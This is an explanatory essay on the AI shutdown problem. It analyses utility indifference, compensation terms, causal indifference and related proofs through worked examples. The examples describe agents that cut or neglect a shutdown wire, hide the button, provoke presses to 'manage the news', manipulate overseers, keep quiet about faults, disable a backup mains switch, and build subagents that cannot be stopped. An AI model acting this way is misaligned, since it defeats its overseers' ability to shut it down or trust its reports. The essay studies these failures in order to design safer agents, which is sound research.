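*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) distinguishes manipulability from stability. Something is manipulable if deliberate action can easily turn it to bad ends, and stable if unmotivated action is unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is both, because it opens under the right pressure in the right places but not through fumbling. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes that thing safe only if it is stable.

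Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation service whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. They removed the incentive to shape users' tastes by scoring the recommenders as if those tastes had developed without the recommenders' influence. This slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people topics they already liked.

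The influence may also be systematic. In the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, researchers who had developed the idea of a control incentive agreed that an agent without one may still influence something as a side effect of pursuing its objective. They thought this especially likely when that thing is statistically related to what the agent is rewarded for. The weekly reports fit that description if the people who approve the supplies also watch the button, because an agent that learns which reports get supplies approved will also learn which reports put its overseers at ease.

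Small costs therefore deter the agent from interference that would only change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed. If interference takes no effort or resources, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent interferes, and if interference is useful for something else, the agent interferes. The same limit applies to Armstrong's guard. An indifferent AI will not go to any trouble to save itself from the explosives, but it evaluates each plan as if they will fail to explode. The guard could then telephone for help, so the AI may find it worthwhile to overpower him first.

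## Why does the agent have no reason to keep the switch working?

A shutdown button can stop working even if the agent never touches it. Wires corrode, programs change, and the agent may build new machines that have no connection to the button. The fourth of the 2015 conditions requires the agent to build such machines, or subagents, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues concluded that their own design "fails entirely" to meet this condition.

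### The construction project

Their example is an agent that is about to start a construction project and must first write new software to control the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power.

Suppose that the extra work lowers v_N from 10 to 9.99 and that, after a press, U_S is 0 if the machines halt and −100 if they keep running.

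| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| v_N | 9.99 | 10 |
| v_S | 0 | −100 |
| Compensation, f = v_N − v_S | 9.99 | 110 |
| Value after a press, v_S + f | 9.99 | 10 |

Leaving out the safe halt lowers v_S by 100. The compensation term subtracts v_S, so it rises by 100 and cancels the loss. It also adds v_N, which is 0.01 higher because the agent saved work. The agent therefore expects to be 0.01 better off with machines that nobody can stop, even when somebody tries to stop them. If U_S scored the runaway machines at −1,000,000, the compensation would be 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10.

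The agent is in the same position as a warehouse owner whose insurer will pay for everything a fire destroys. A smoke alarm would reduce the damage and the payout equally, so the owner has no financial reason to spend even a penny on one.

Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper states the general result. If one first action has a v_N that is higher by ε and another has a v_S that is higher by δ, the agent prefers the action with the higher v_N, however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows directly from Theorem 4, by which the agent always prefers the action with the higher v_N, regardless of v_S.

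A better shutdown utility would not help. Soares and colleagues assume for the theorem that U_S already gives a low score to anything that leaves the agent unable to shut down fully. The agent acts on that score once someone presses the button, but by then it has already built the machines.

Much of a good shutdown has to be prepared beforehand. Soares and colleagues point out that immediately cutting off control of heavy machinery could endanger people nearby, and that taking down a half-finished building could require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

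### Repairs, warnings and subagents

In the running example, the wire between the button and the machinery needs the same kind of preparation. Testing and mending it lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, so the agent refuses. If the repair didn't lower utility, it would tie at 10 with leaving the switch alone, hiding the button, provoking a press and cutting the wire, and the tie-breaking rule would pick one of the five. An agent that picked at random would then keep running against the overseers' wishes in 19.1% of cases, down from 23.9% when only four actions were tied. An agent that took the first action in an alphabetical list would still cut the wire. An agent that left the switch alone by default would leave the fault in place, even though mending it wouldn't lower its utility.

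Repairs that lose the agent nothing must be rare, since Soares and colleagues count any time or computing power taken from other work as a loss. Thornley observes that resisting shutdown almost always uses resources. Maintenance does too, so the small use of resources that deters an agent from damaging its button also deters it from maintaining the button. Without repairs, a working wire with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing within ten years.

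Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment, treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the basic specification. Designers might prefer an AI that stays passive when people try to shut it down over one that actively tries to help them. But a passive agent is safe only if someone else maintains the switch and knows when it is broken.

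Soares and colleagues therefore ask a corrigible agent to at least report a broken button. Writing a warning takes little effort, but the overseers' response could set back the agent's work. If they would stop the machinery for an hour to replace the wire, and the lost hour would lower v_N by 0.05, the agent does better to keep quiet. It would do so to save an hour's work, with no aim of avoiding a press. The agent whose reassuring reports got its supplies approved sooner would have a similar reason to leave out the fault. It would report the fault reliably only if the report helped its work, for example because the same wire carried data it needed.

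The problem grows with each subagent, because somebody may need to stop that one too. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method applies the argument to an AI that can rewrite its own code. If the AI's goals just combine normal work with shutting down on command, it should add a shutdown function when its code lacks one. Compensation removes the reason to add one, because the expected bonus after a press rises by enough to offset the disaster that a press would cause without the function. The article credits the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two co-authors of the 2015 paper, and adds the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

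The simplest subagent would pursue U_N alone, with no button and no compensation. It would have the ordinary reason to resist shutdown, because it would not automatically inherit its maker's indifference. The maker would have a slight reason to avoid a design that wasted effort on self-defence, which would lower v_N, but would not use any resources to make the subagent obedient.

### Why not drop the subtraction?

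The agent stops caring how well a shutdown goes because the compensation term subtracts v_S. A designer could drop that subtraction, so that after a press the agent receives U_S plus v_N(a). The expected value of an action a is then v_N(a) + p × v_S(a), where p is the chance of a press. In the wire example, leaving the switch alone is worth 7.5, hiding the button 9.5 and mending the wire 9.99, so the agent mends the wire.

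This works only because a full shutdown happens to score 0. Adding 1 to every U_S score would not change which shutdowns U_S favours, but an agent able to combine two actions would then mend the wire and provoke a press. If 1 were subtracted instead, it would mend the wire and hide the button. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an earlier forum post, rejects a formula that does not subtract the new goal's expected value, because of the same sensitivity to shifts in scores. If the new goal ranked outcomes exactly as the old one did but scored each 10 lower, the agent would resist the change. If it scored each 10 higher, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 to bring the change about. The post therefore subtracts the new goal's expected value, which makes the agent ignore such shifts but also ignore how well the new goal will be served.

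### How much should an agent spend on upkeep?

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their conditions. The fourth requires obedient subagents, and the fifth requires the agent to maximise U_N "otherwise". A pure U_N maximiser would take the extra 0.01 from the disobedient machines, however low they scored on U_S, so an agent that gives up the 0.01 is not maximising U_N before the press. One could read "otherwise" as letting the agent give up some U_N for obedience, but then somebody has to decide how much.

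They leave that question open, but they reject the answer "at all costs". An agent that followed it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

An agent without compensation will give up some work to keep the switch working, but how much depends on an arbitrary number, the score its designers assign to a failure to stop. Suppose the agent can only mend the wire or leave the switch alone. If the designers score a failure at −100, the agent would give up as much as 5 of its 10 units of work to remove a 5% chance of a faulty wire. At −10 it would give up at most 0.5, and at −1,000 it would give up all 10. All three scores rank a full shutdown above a failure, so the designers can't use that ranking to choose among them.

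The conflict extends beyond the 2015 paper, because later work such as Nayebi (2026) uses the same five conditions to define corrigibility. Designers could add a small bonus for upkeep to directly set how much the agent would give up to keep the switch working, and Holtman reports a compensated agent that protects part of its safety mechanism.

### Does Armstrong's version avoid the failure?

Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, though it still makes agents take bad gambles because they act as if they had incorrect beliefs. They cite a then-unpublished paper, *AI Motivated Value Selection*. It came out in 2015 as *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, and the published design has the same failure.

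In Armstrong's design, the agent pursues a goal u until it receives a signal to change to a goal v. As with the detonator, the signal first passes through a chance event, which here has a tiny probability of blocking it permanently. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. E stands for an expected value. The formula makes the same two corrections as f, with a blocked signal in place of an unpressed button.

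If u is U_N and v is U_S, the wire example gives the same result as before. Leaving the switch alone is worth −5 + 5 + 10 = 10 on average after the change, and cutting the wire is worth −100 + 100 + 10 = 10. Mending the wire is worth 0 − 0 + 9.99 = 9.99. Armstrong proves a lemma showing that, in general, an agent that will soon change to v is indifferent among actions that affect v but not u.

Armstrong also acknowledges that this leaves the AI with no motive to protect the button's setup. The AI may dismantle it for raw materials, so indifference "must be combined with more active measures". A footnote summarises the objection from Soares and colleagues that the agent may not preserve the mechanism for updating its values, or may create subagents without it. Armstrong thought a small change to the method might resolve this. He was an author of both papers, and each cites an unpublished version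 of the other, so the favourable description may refer to an earlier draft.

The remark that the agent acts "as if" it held a certain belief is accurate if read literally, because the agent's actual beliefs stay true. Armstrong avoided giving a false belief to a potential superintelligence because he thought doing so could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

Acting as though the signal will be blocked can still lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose the agent can raise u by 2 today or by 3 next month, but not both, and knows that its goal will change from u to v next week. It waits, because 3 would be better if the signal were blocked. By next month it is pursuing v instead, so it achieves neither gain. The 2015 compensation term produces the same behaviour.

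### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A shutdown button also depends on the person who presses it. If the agent leaves that person misinformed, a working wire may not help. Carey and Everitt model both the wire and the person. In their model, the agent acts, the human asks for a shutdown or does not, and the agent responds. The system, including any subagents, then stops or keeps running. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the shutdown takes place, so it can represent an agent that has already cut its wire, tries to obey, and fails to stop.

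An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties. It is obedient if the whole system is certain to stop whenever the human asks, even after requests the human would never make. It ensures vigilance if the human asks for a shutdown whenever the available information indicates that continuing would be worse. It is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant human would then have good reason to keep it running.

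Together these properties guarantee that the human does no worse than neutral on average. The human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and the system complies, so it carries on only when that is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as with a system that always shuts down, and the caution property ensures that such a system is worth at least zero to the human on average.

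This standard is strict enough that even leaving the switch alone fails it in the wire example, because one press in twenty does not stop the machinery. Of the five actions, only mending the wire makes the agent obedient, and the agent rejects it to save 0.01.

### Why every optimal action has to be safe

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 on utility indifference establishes only a weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent need only obey requests that have some chance of occurring. Even this weaker result requires every optimal first action to keep the human vigilant and the agent able to obey, because the tie-breaking rule might select any of those actions.

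The proof shows only that the agent takes one of the optimal actions, not which one, and then assumes that all of them are safe.

The rest of the proof shows that the agent will obey if it still can. The shutdown utility is a penalty, k, for failing to stop on request, and k must be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain from its normal goal. The penalty works at the second decision, when the compensation is already fixed. At the first decision, the compensation rises with k, as it did for the runaway machines, so even a very large penalty does not deter the agent from losing its ability to obey. Because the design gives the agent no reason to preserve this ability, the proposition has to assume that it survives. The corresponding result for causal indifference, Proposition 17, requires only that some obedient policy exist.

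### An obedient agent that does harm

An appendix to the same paper describes an agent that obeys every request it receives and still leaves the human worse off than if it had been shut down from the start. The human is equally likely to want the agent to run or to stop and, without interference, asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. But the agent can first manipulate the human, so that a human who wants a shutdown fails to ask for one half the time.

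The agent's normal reward is 1 for running, plus a small amount γ if it manipulates the human. Letting the system run is worth 1 to a human who wants it to run and −3 to one who wants it to stop, while a shutdown is worth 0. (The utility formula printed in the appendix gives different payoffs, but they do not produce its stated average of −1/4, whereas 1 and −3 do.) If the agent manipulates the human, there are three possible outcomes:

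| What the human wants | Chance | What the human asks for | What the agent does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system to run | 50% | No shutdown | Runs | 1 |
| A shutdown, and the manipulation fails | 25% | A shutdown | Shuts down | 0 |
| A shutdown, and the manipulation works | 25% | No shutdown | Runs | −3 |

The human's average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25. It would be 0.5 without manipulation and 0 with the system permanently off.

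A compensated agent compares its first actions by their normal reward when no shutdown request comes. Manipulating the human is worth 1 + γ and leaving the human alone is worth 1, so the agent manipulates whenever γ is above zero. It is obedient, because it then does exactly as the human asks, but it has not ensured vigilance.

Carey and Everitt consider only positive values of γ, but a small difference in γ near zero can change the human's outcome. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility even slightly, γ is negative and leaving the human alone is the only optimal first action. All four conditions of Proposition 16 then hold, and the human gets 0.5. If γ is exactly zero, the two actions tie, and the human's average is either 0.5 or −0.25 depending on the tie-breaking rule. The proposition gives no guarantee in that case because one of the tied actions violates the vigilance condition.

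Carey and Everitt propose a different algorithm that turns the three properties into constraints. The agent maximises its normal goal, but only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. No gain in normal utility can then justify cutting the wire or manipulating the human. However, the agent would give up any amount of normal utility to stay obedient, and since no real wire is certain to work, it could end up doing the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about. The algorithm also needs a way to assess vigilance and caution, which Carey and Everitt define using the human's true utility function. As they point out, designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give it instructions.

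## Can an agent prepare for shutdown without caring whether it comes?

A compensated agent neglects its shutdown button because it ignores how well a shutdown would go, but it may still care whether the button is pressed. It rates each first action by v_N, the normal utility it can expect if nobody presses the button. It can raise v_N without doing better work by arranging for the button to be pressed when outcomes are bad.

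### Pressing the button on bad news

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so v_N for building the arm is 10.

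If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the compensation term brings its utility up to v_N, which is 10. The agent therefore gets 10 whichever way the coin lands. It strictly prefers to build the arm, so no tie-breaking rule can prevent it from doing so. It would build the arm even if the work lowered its normal utility by 4.

The agent has to build the arm before the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can expect nothing from U_N whether or not the button is pressed, so pressing it would no longer help.

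The outcome the agent hopes for can be arbitrarily unlikely. The agent in the wire example would give up work worth a guaranteed 10 for a scheme that yields 11 once in a thousand attempts and nothing otherwise, provided that every failure led to a button press. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle anything that pressed the button after good news. Soares and colleagues add that if people tended to shut the agent down when things went very well by its own standards, it would have an incentive to change those people. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that somebody else would press it. The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces material accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that describes an agent terrifying its user after each setback to get the button pressed.

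Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. For an agent with an arm, an unpressed button is good news because it means the coin landed heads. But the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and left the details to later work.

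### Compensation at the moment of the press

The arm pays off because the 2015 compensation term depends only on the first action. Every press that follows the action brings the same compensation, however badly things have gone in the meantime. One repair is to calculate the term from the situation at the moment of the press. If h stands for everything that has happened up to then, the new term is

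f(h) = v_N(h) − v_S(h)

where v_N(h) is the normal utility the agent could still have expected without the press, and v_S(h) is the shutdown utility it can expect with it.

In the coin example, the arm presses the button only after tails. At that point the agent could have expected 0 from its normal goal, so it gets 0. Heads still gives it 10, so building the arm is worth 5 on average, the same as watching. The repair has replaced a perverse preference with a tie. If building the arm takes any effort, the agent watches. Otherwise its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule, and an agent that picks the first action alphabetically will build the arm.

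The idea predates the objection. Armstrong's detonator already compared only worlds with the same history up to the chance event, and the single term that Armstrong and O'Rourke add when an agent switches rewards works the same way.

### Alice and Bob

In late 2025, a reader rediscovered the repair in a discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* on the forum LessWrong, and illustrated it with an example about two people in London.

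Bob wants to reach Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight, so he hurries. He carries a radio receiver. Alice is running errands elsewhere in the city, carrying a transmitter with a button. She may press it deliberately or by bumping into something, or Bob may take it from her and press it himself. In each case, Bob can no longer earn anything at the bridge and has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The receiver records where he is at that moment, estimates his travel time to each landmark, and adjusts his reward to cancel the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10.

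Suppose the press comes at ten o'clock. Bob would have earned £100 at the bridge. He now earns £90 at the cathedral plus the £10, so he has no reason to keep the button away from Alice or to grab it.

The device also takes account of the traffic when Bob presses the button, which stops him from managing the news. Suppose his journey takes 40 minutes, with an even chance of a jam that adds another 20. Under the 2015 rule, he could commit to pressing the button whenever he met a jam, and every journey would then count as 40 minutes. With the device, a journey in which he presses the button in a jam counts as 60 minutes, so his average is 50 minutes whatever he does with the button.

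No button could do these calculations in practice, but the reader points out that it doesn't have to. Bob's reward can be one long rule, fixed before he sets out, with an entry for each time and place the button might be pressed. Alternatively, an actuary who knows everything that happened can work out the payment afterwards. The reader thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of swapping one goal for another at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the swap, but acknowledges that it is very close to Armstrong's method with a known correction.

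This is right as a claim about incentives to control the button, as long as the estimates are good. But Bob will not prepare for the cathedral. Suppose a slightly slower route to the bridge passes close to both landmarks, and at ten o'clock it would put him 21 minutes from the bridge and only 5 from the cathedral. If the button were then pressed, he would reach the cathedral 25 minutes sooner than from the direct route. However, the device would deduct £16 from his £115, leaving him £99, against £100 on the direct route. Bob won't take such a detour even if it adds only one second. If both routes to the bridge took equally long, his tie-breaking rule would determine whether he was 5 or 30 minutes from the cathedral when the button was pressed.

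For the same reason, the agent in the wire example still leaves the fault in place.

### What the calculation has to include

The repair also fails if the compensation leaves out a factor that determined whether the button was pressed. Jessica Taylor found such a case in an exchange with Armstrong under the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference*. An agent that wants paperclips builds a subagent and then goes to sleep, so it learns nothing more. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit. The subagent can also press a button that changes the sleeping agent's goal to staples.

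If the subagent never presses the button, the agent can expect 5.5 paperclips. Suppose instead that the agent designs the subagent to press whenever it receives five units or fewer. The unpressed cases then average 8 paperclips. The sleeping agent doesn't know how much material arrived, so if the compensation term is based on the agent's own estimates, the pressed cases also count as 8. The agent has again managed the news, this time by using a subagent that knows more than it does.

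Armstrong's answer was to compare a press that works with a press that fails, as in the detonator, so that the compensation equals what the agent could have expected after a failed press. A press now counts as evidence that little material arrived, 3 units on average. The scheme is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, which only ties with never pressing.

The post is mainly about a remaining gap. The compensation depends on the agent's own estimator, so an agent that expects its goal to change can gain by altering the estimator to overrate the old goal and underrate the new one. Armstrong proposes a second layer of compensation to remove that gain.

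### Giving both goals a fixed weight

None of these versions gives the agent a reason to prepare, because they all cancel the shutdown utility. To prepare, an agent must count both goals before it knows which one it will have to pursue. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method considers the simplest way to do that, which is to drop the compensation and use fixed weights. For example, the agent might weight the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button at 75% and the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does at 25%, however likely a press is. It would then mend the wire, because doing so lowers the weighted normal utility by 0.0075 and raises the weighted shutdown utility by 1.25.

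But one part still covers only the cases where the button is pressed, and the other only the cases where it isn't, so the agent can again control which outcomes fall under each. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and the agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and behave as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

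Using the true chance of a press as the weight does not help. Suppose that both goals count an impact as equally bad, and that the agent starts with a weight of 99% on a press. Its best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which moves the impacts into the unpressed cases, where they count for 1%. But the asteroid misses only 1% of the time, so under that plan the true chance of a press is 1%. With the weight corrected to 1%, the best plan is to press only if the asteroid hits, which returns the chance of a press to 99%, so the agent never settles on a plan that matches its weights.

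### Causal indifference

In both the coin and asteroid examples, the agent mistakenly treats the state of the button as evidence about the rest of the world. A barometer needle that points to rain is evidence of rain, but someone who moves the needle by hand learns nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. E[U_N | no press] is the average of U_N over the cases in which no press happens to occur, while E[U_N | do(no press)] is its average over all cases, with the button kept unpressed in each.

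If the button cannot go down, the arm in the coin example pushes on it after tails without effect, and the agent gets nothing. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, described an agent that values both goals in this way, and Carey and Everitt call the design causal indifference. In their version, the agent maximises

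E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The agent's score is the sum of two values: what its normal goal would be worth if the shutdown button were forced to stay unpressed, and what its shutdown goal would be worth if the button were forced to be pressed. The agent can influence the actual chance of a press, but that chance doesn't appear in the sum.

Taylor shows how a rare chance event could impose the button's state. A hidden three-sided die almost always lands on blank, and the button then works normally. Very rarely, it lands on *a*, and a mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. Equally rarely, it lands on *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down. The agent can see the button but can't see the die. Its utility function counts U_N only in worlds where the die lands on *a*, and U_S only where it lands on *b*. Nothing the agent does to the button matters in those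 worlds, so it has no reason to press it or guard it. But it doesn't know which goal it will have to pursue, so it prepares for both. Taylor expects it to gather resources before the press is due and to put off important decisions until afterwards.

In the wire example, this design reverses the agent's attitude to maintenance. The table adds two combined actions, still on the assumption that hiding the button and provoking a press take no effort.

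| First action | U_N, non-press imposed | U_S, press imposed | Total | Runs on against the overseers' wishes | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | −5 | 5 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Hide the button | 10 | −5 | 5 | 40.5% | 0% |
| Provoke a press | 10 | −5 | 5 | 2.5% | 38% |
| Cut the wire | 10 | −100 | −90 | 50% | 0% |
| Mend the wire | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 0% | 0% |
| Mend the wire and hide the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 40% | 0% |
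| Mend the wire and provoke a press | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 0% | 40% |

Mending the wire now beats leaving the switch alone by 4.99, whereas under compensation it lost by 0.01. Cutting the wire ranks last, even counting the 0.01 its copper is worth. The agent also chooses correctly in the construction project, because machines that obey the button are worth 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and machines that ignore it are worth 10 − 100 = −90. So an agent can prepare for shutdown without caring whether it comes.

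The agent still has three best actions, and two of them are bad for the overseers. When the press is imposed, a hidden button goes down just as a visible one does, so the agent loses nothing by hiding it. The tie-breaking rule again decides what happens. An agent that takes the first action in an alphabetical list will mend the wire and leave the button in view if the actions are worded as in the table. If a programmer had written "hide the button and mend the wire" instead, the agent would hide the button every time. An agent that picks at random among the three keeps running against the overseers' wishes in 13.3% of cases and stops needlessly in another 13.3%.

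How much the agent spends on preparation still depends on an arbitrary number. Taylor includes an adjustable weight for the two goals, but doubling the weight on U_S has the same effect as doubling every score it assigns. Whatever the weight, the agent would spend the same amount on preparation even if the overseers pressed the button only once in a century.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* aims for the same combination in an agent and its descendants. The agent should respond to its button, not want to manipulate it, and want its child agents and their children to be the same. A reader in the 2025 discussion noted that this proposal also relies on imposed presses. Wentworth, who wrote it, argues that using them avoids news management.

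### What Proposition 17 guarantees

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent if two conditions hold. Such an agent is obedient, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. The first condition is that at least one obedient policy exists. The second is that, once the penalty k for failing to stop is large enough, every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant and is cautious.

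The proof compares the penalty, k, with η, the largest absolute value that expected normal utility can have. An obedient policy never incurs the penalty, so it scores at least −η. A policy that fails to stop with probability δ after an imposed press scores at most η − kδ. If k is greater than 2η/δ, the disobedient policy scores below −η, so the agent never selects it. For an agent that leaves the faulty wire alone, η is 10 and δ is 0.05, so the proof calls for a penalty above 400. But any penalty above 0.2 is enough to make the agent mend the wire, because mending lowers the value of the work by only 0.01.

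Here, no compensation rises to cancel the penalty, so the penalty also deters the agent from losing its ability to obey, and the theorem requires only that one obedient policy exist. Unlike the result for utility indifference, the theorem doesn't need every instruction to have some chance of being given, because imposing a button press that would never have happened doesn't involve dividing by zero. The theorem is also stronger because it covers obedience to requests the human would never make.

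The vigilance condition has hardly changed, however, and must still hold for every tied policy. It fails in the wire example because one of the optimal policies hides the button. A larger penalty would not exclude that policy, because the policy already stops the machinery after every imposed press.

### What the agent has no reason to tell anyone

Causal indifference makes the agent more honest about the switch. Suppose that it cannot repair the wire itself but can report the fault, and that the overseers' repair would take an hour of its working time, worth 0.05. Reporting is worth 9.95 + 0 = 9.95 and silence is worth 5, so the agent reports the fault, whereas a compensated agent would have kept quiet.

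But the agent gains nothing from helping the overseers decide whether to press the button, because both the press and the non-press are imposed regardless of how well informed they are. Carey and Everitt therefore find that causal indifference gives no incentive to inform the human properly. The design also fails in their example of the obedient agent that manipulates a human for a small extra reward, γ. If the agent values a proper shutdown at β, manipulating is worth 1 + γ + β and leaving the human alone is worth 1 + β, so it manipulates for any γ above zero. The human again ends up with an average of −0.25.

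The reassuring weekly reports persist in the same way. They raise the value of the agent's work by 0.05 and don't affect the imposed press, so mending the wire and writing them is worth 10.04, compared with 9.99 for mending the wire and reporting plainly. The agent strictly prefers the reassuring reports, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help.

### Planning for a button that does not work

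A causally indifferent agent evaluates its normal goal in a world where the button stays up even if the overseers push it, which hardly ever happens. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method raises the suspicion that the agent might misbehave because it treats the press as disconnected from its usual causes, and so gives the actual world little or no probability. Taylor describes two ways the agent could misbehave for this reason.

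One problem is that the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose somebody offers it a bet that pays 3 units if the overseers push the button and it fails to go down, but the agent must pay 2 units if they leave the button alone. With a non-press imposed, the agent assigns an even chance to each outcome, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and accepts. But a working button goes down when the overseers push it, so the agent never collects the 3 units and loses 2 whenever they leave the button alone. Compensation has a similar weakness. Armstrong concedes, in the discussion of *Double indifference is better indifference*, that his agent will bet at any odds against its goal ever changing.

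A better formula may not be able to remove such bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition called "sane pure bets". That condition constrains how the agent ranks actions that make the event equally likely.

Taylor's other problem, which she credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If people push the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the AI by other means, perhaps with bombs. That would reduce what the AI can achieve under its normal goal, so it has a reason to prevent their resistance in advance, for instance by manipulating them. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* raises a similar objection to designs that compare a successful change of goal with a failed attempt. After a failed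 attempt, people try again, try to shut the AI down, and panic at such an improbable event. Comparing worlds in which people choose one goal with worlds in which they choose the other would be better, but it lets the agent manage the news again.

Suppose the overseers in the wire example can also cut the mains power, and would do so if the button failed. With a non-press imposed, they push a dead button in half of all cases and then cut the power, making the agent's work worthless. Mending the wire is then worth only about 5. If the agent also disables the mains switch, the total rises to 8.99, even after deducting 1 for disabling it. The agent therefore disables the switch. This undermines Thornley's advice to give an agent several independent off-switches. Designers could treat cutting the mains as another way of pressing the button and impose its absence too, but they would have to do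 the same for every other way people might stop the machinery. Taylor considers telling people not to resort to bombs when the button fails, but calls that solution "both brittle and unrealistic".

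## How exact must the balance be, and does it survive learning?

A compensated agent is indifferent to its shutdown button only while the compensation term is exactly right. Suppose the term is wrong by some amount e, so that a press after action a leaves the agent with v_N(a) + e instead of v_N(a). If p is the chance of a press, the action is worth

(1 − p) × v_N(a) + p × [v_N(a) + e] = v_N(a) + e × p

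Exact compensation removes the chance of a press from the agent's calculation, and any error puts it back. In the wire example, an error of 1 in either direction changes the values as follows:

| First action | Chance of a press | e = −1 | e = 0 | e = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9.1 | 10 | 10.9 |
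| Cut the wire | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Test and mend the wire | 0.5 | 9.49 | 9.99 | 10.49 |

The agent hides the button if the compensation is too low and provokes a press if it is too high. Even an error of one millionth would be enough to cause either behavior, because the agent picks the option it values more, however small the difference. A default of leaving the button alone no longer helps, because it applies only to ties.

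The agent will also sacrifice some of its normal utility to change the chance of a press, up to the size of the error times the change in probability. Hiding the button lowers that chance by 0.4, so with an error of −1 the agent would sacrifice up to 0.4 of its normal utility to hide it. With an error of +1, it would sacrifice as much to provoke a press.

The same calculation gives the error that designers can tolerate. If hiding and provoking each lower v_N by 0.01, neither is worthwhile if the error is below 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 0.025. If each lowers it by 1, the margin is 2.5. The margin shrinks when the agent loses less by manipulation, which Soares and colleagues also note of a fixed reward for shutting down.

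### Where errors come from

Suppose the designers estimate v_S by testing shutdown on 100 machines with the same kind of wire. On average five machines fail to stop, and a count of exactly five gives the correct v_S of −5 and the correct compensation of 15. But the chance of exactly five failures is only 18%. In 38% of cases the designers see more than five, set the compensation too high, and get an agent that provokes a press.

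In the other 44% they see fewer than five and set it too low, so the agent cuts the wire. A cut wire always fails, so the designers' figure for that action is exactly right and its value stays at 10, while the value of hiding the button falls to 9.9 or less. The error can differ between actions, and here the agent chooses the most harmful action because its result is the easiest to predict.

All this assumes that the agent knows the true failure rate and that the compensation term is based on a different figure. If the agent used the same estimate of v_S to set the term and to value its options, any error in the estimate would cancel, because −3 + 13 and −5 + 15 both equal 10. Compensation is therefore more robust when the agent calculates it than when people supply the number.

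Compensation that was correct at first can also become wrong later. Besides the lottery winner, who has more to lose from a press, Soares and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an agent suffers a setback and has its button pressed to escape the loss. If the agent's work in the wire example fell in value from 10 to 7 while the compensation stayed at 15, the agent would end up with 10 after a press and 7 without one. Provoking a press would then be worth 9.7, against 8.5 for leaving the switch alone. The 2015 design avoids this by adjusting the compensation as the agent acts and observes.

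### Thornley's three theorems

Compensation creates the balance artificially. Without it, an agent would be balanced only by chance, and three theorems that Thornley proved in 2024 suggest this would rarely happen.

The First Theorem applies when the agent can affect only the chance of a press. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- How it ranks two options doesn't depend on which other options it has (Option Set Independence).
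- It plans ahead by predicting what it will choose at the next step.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
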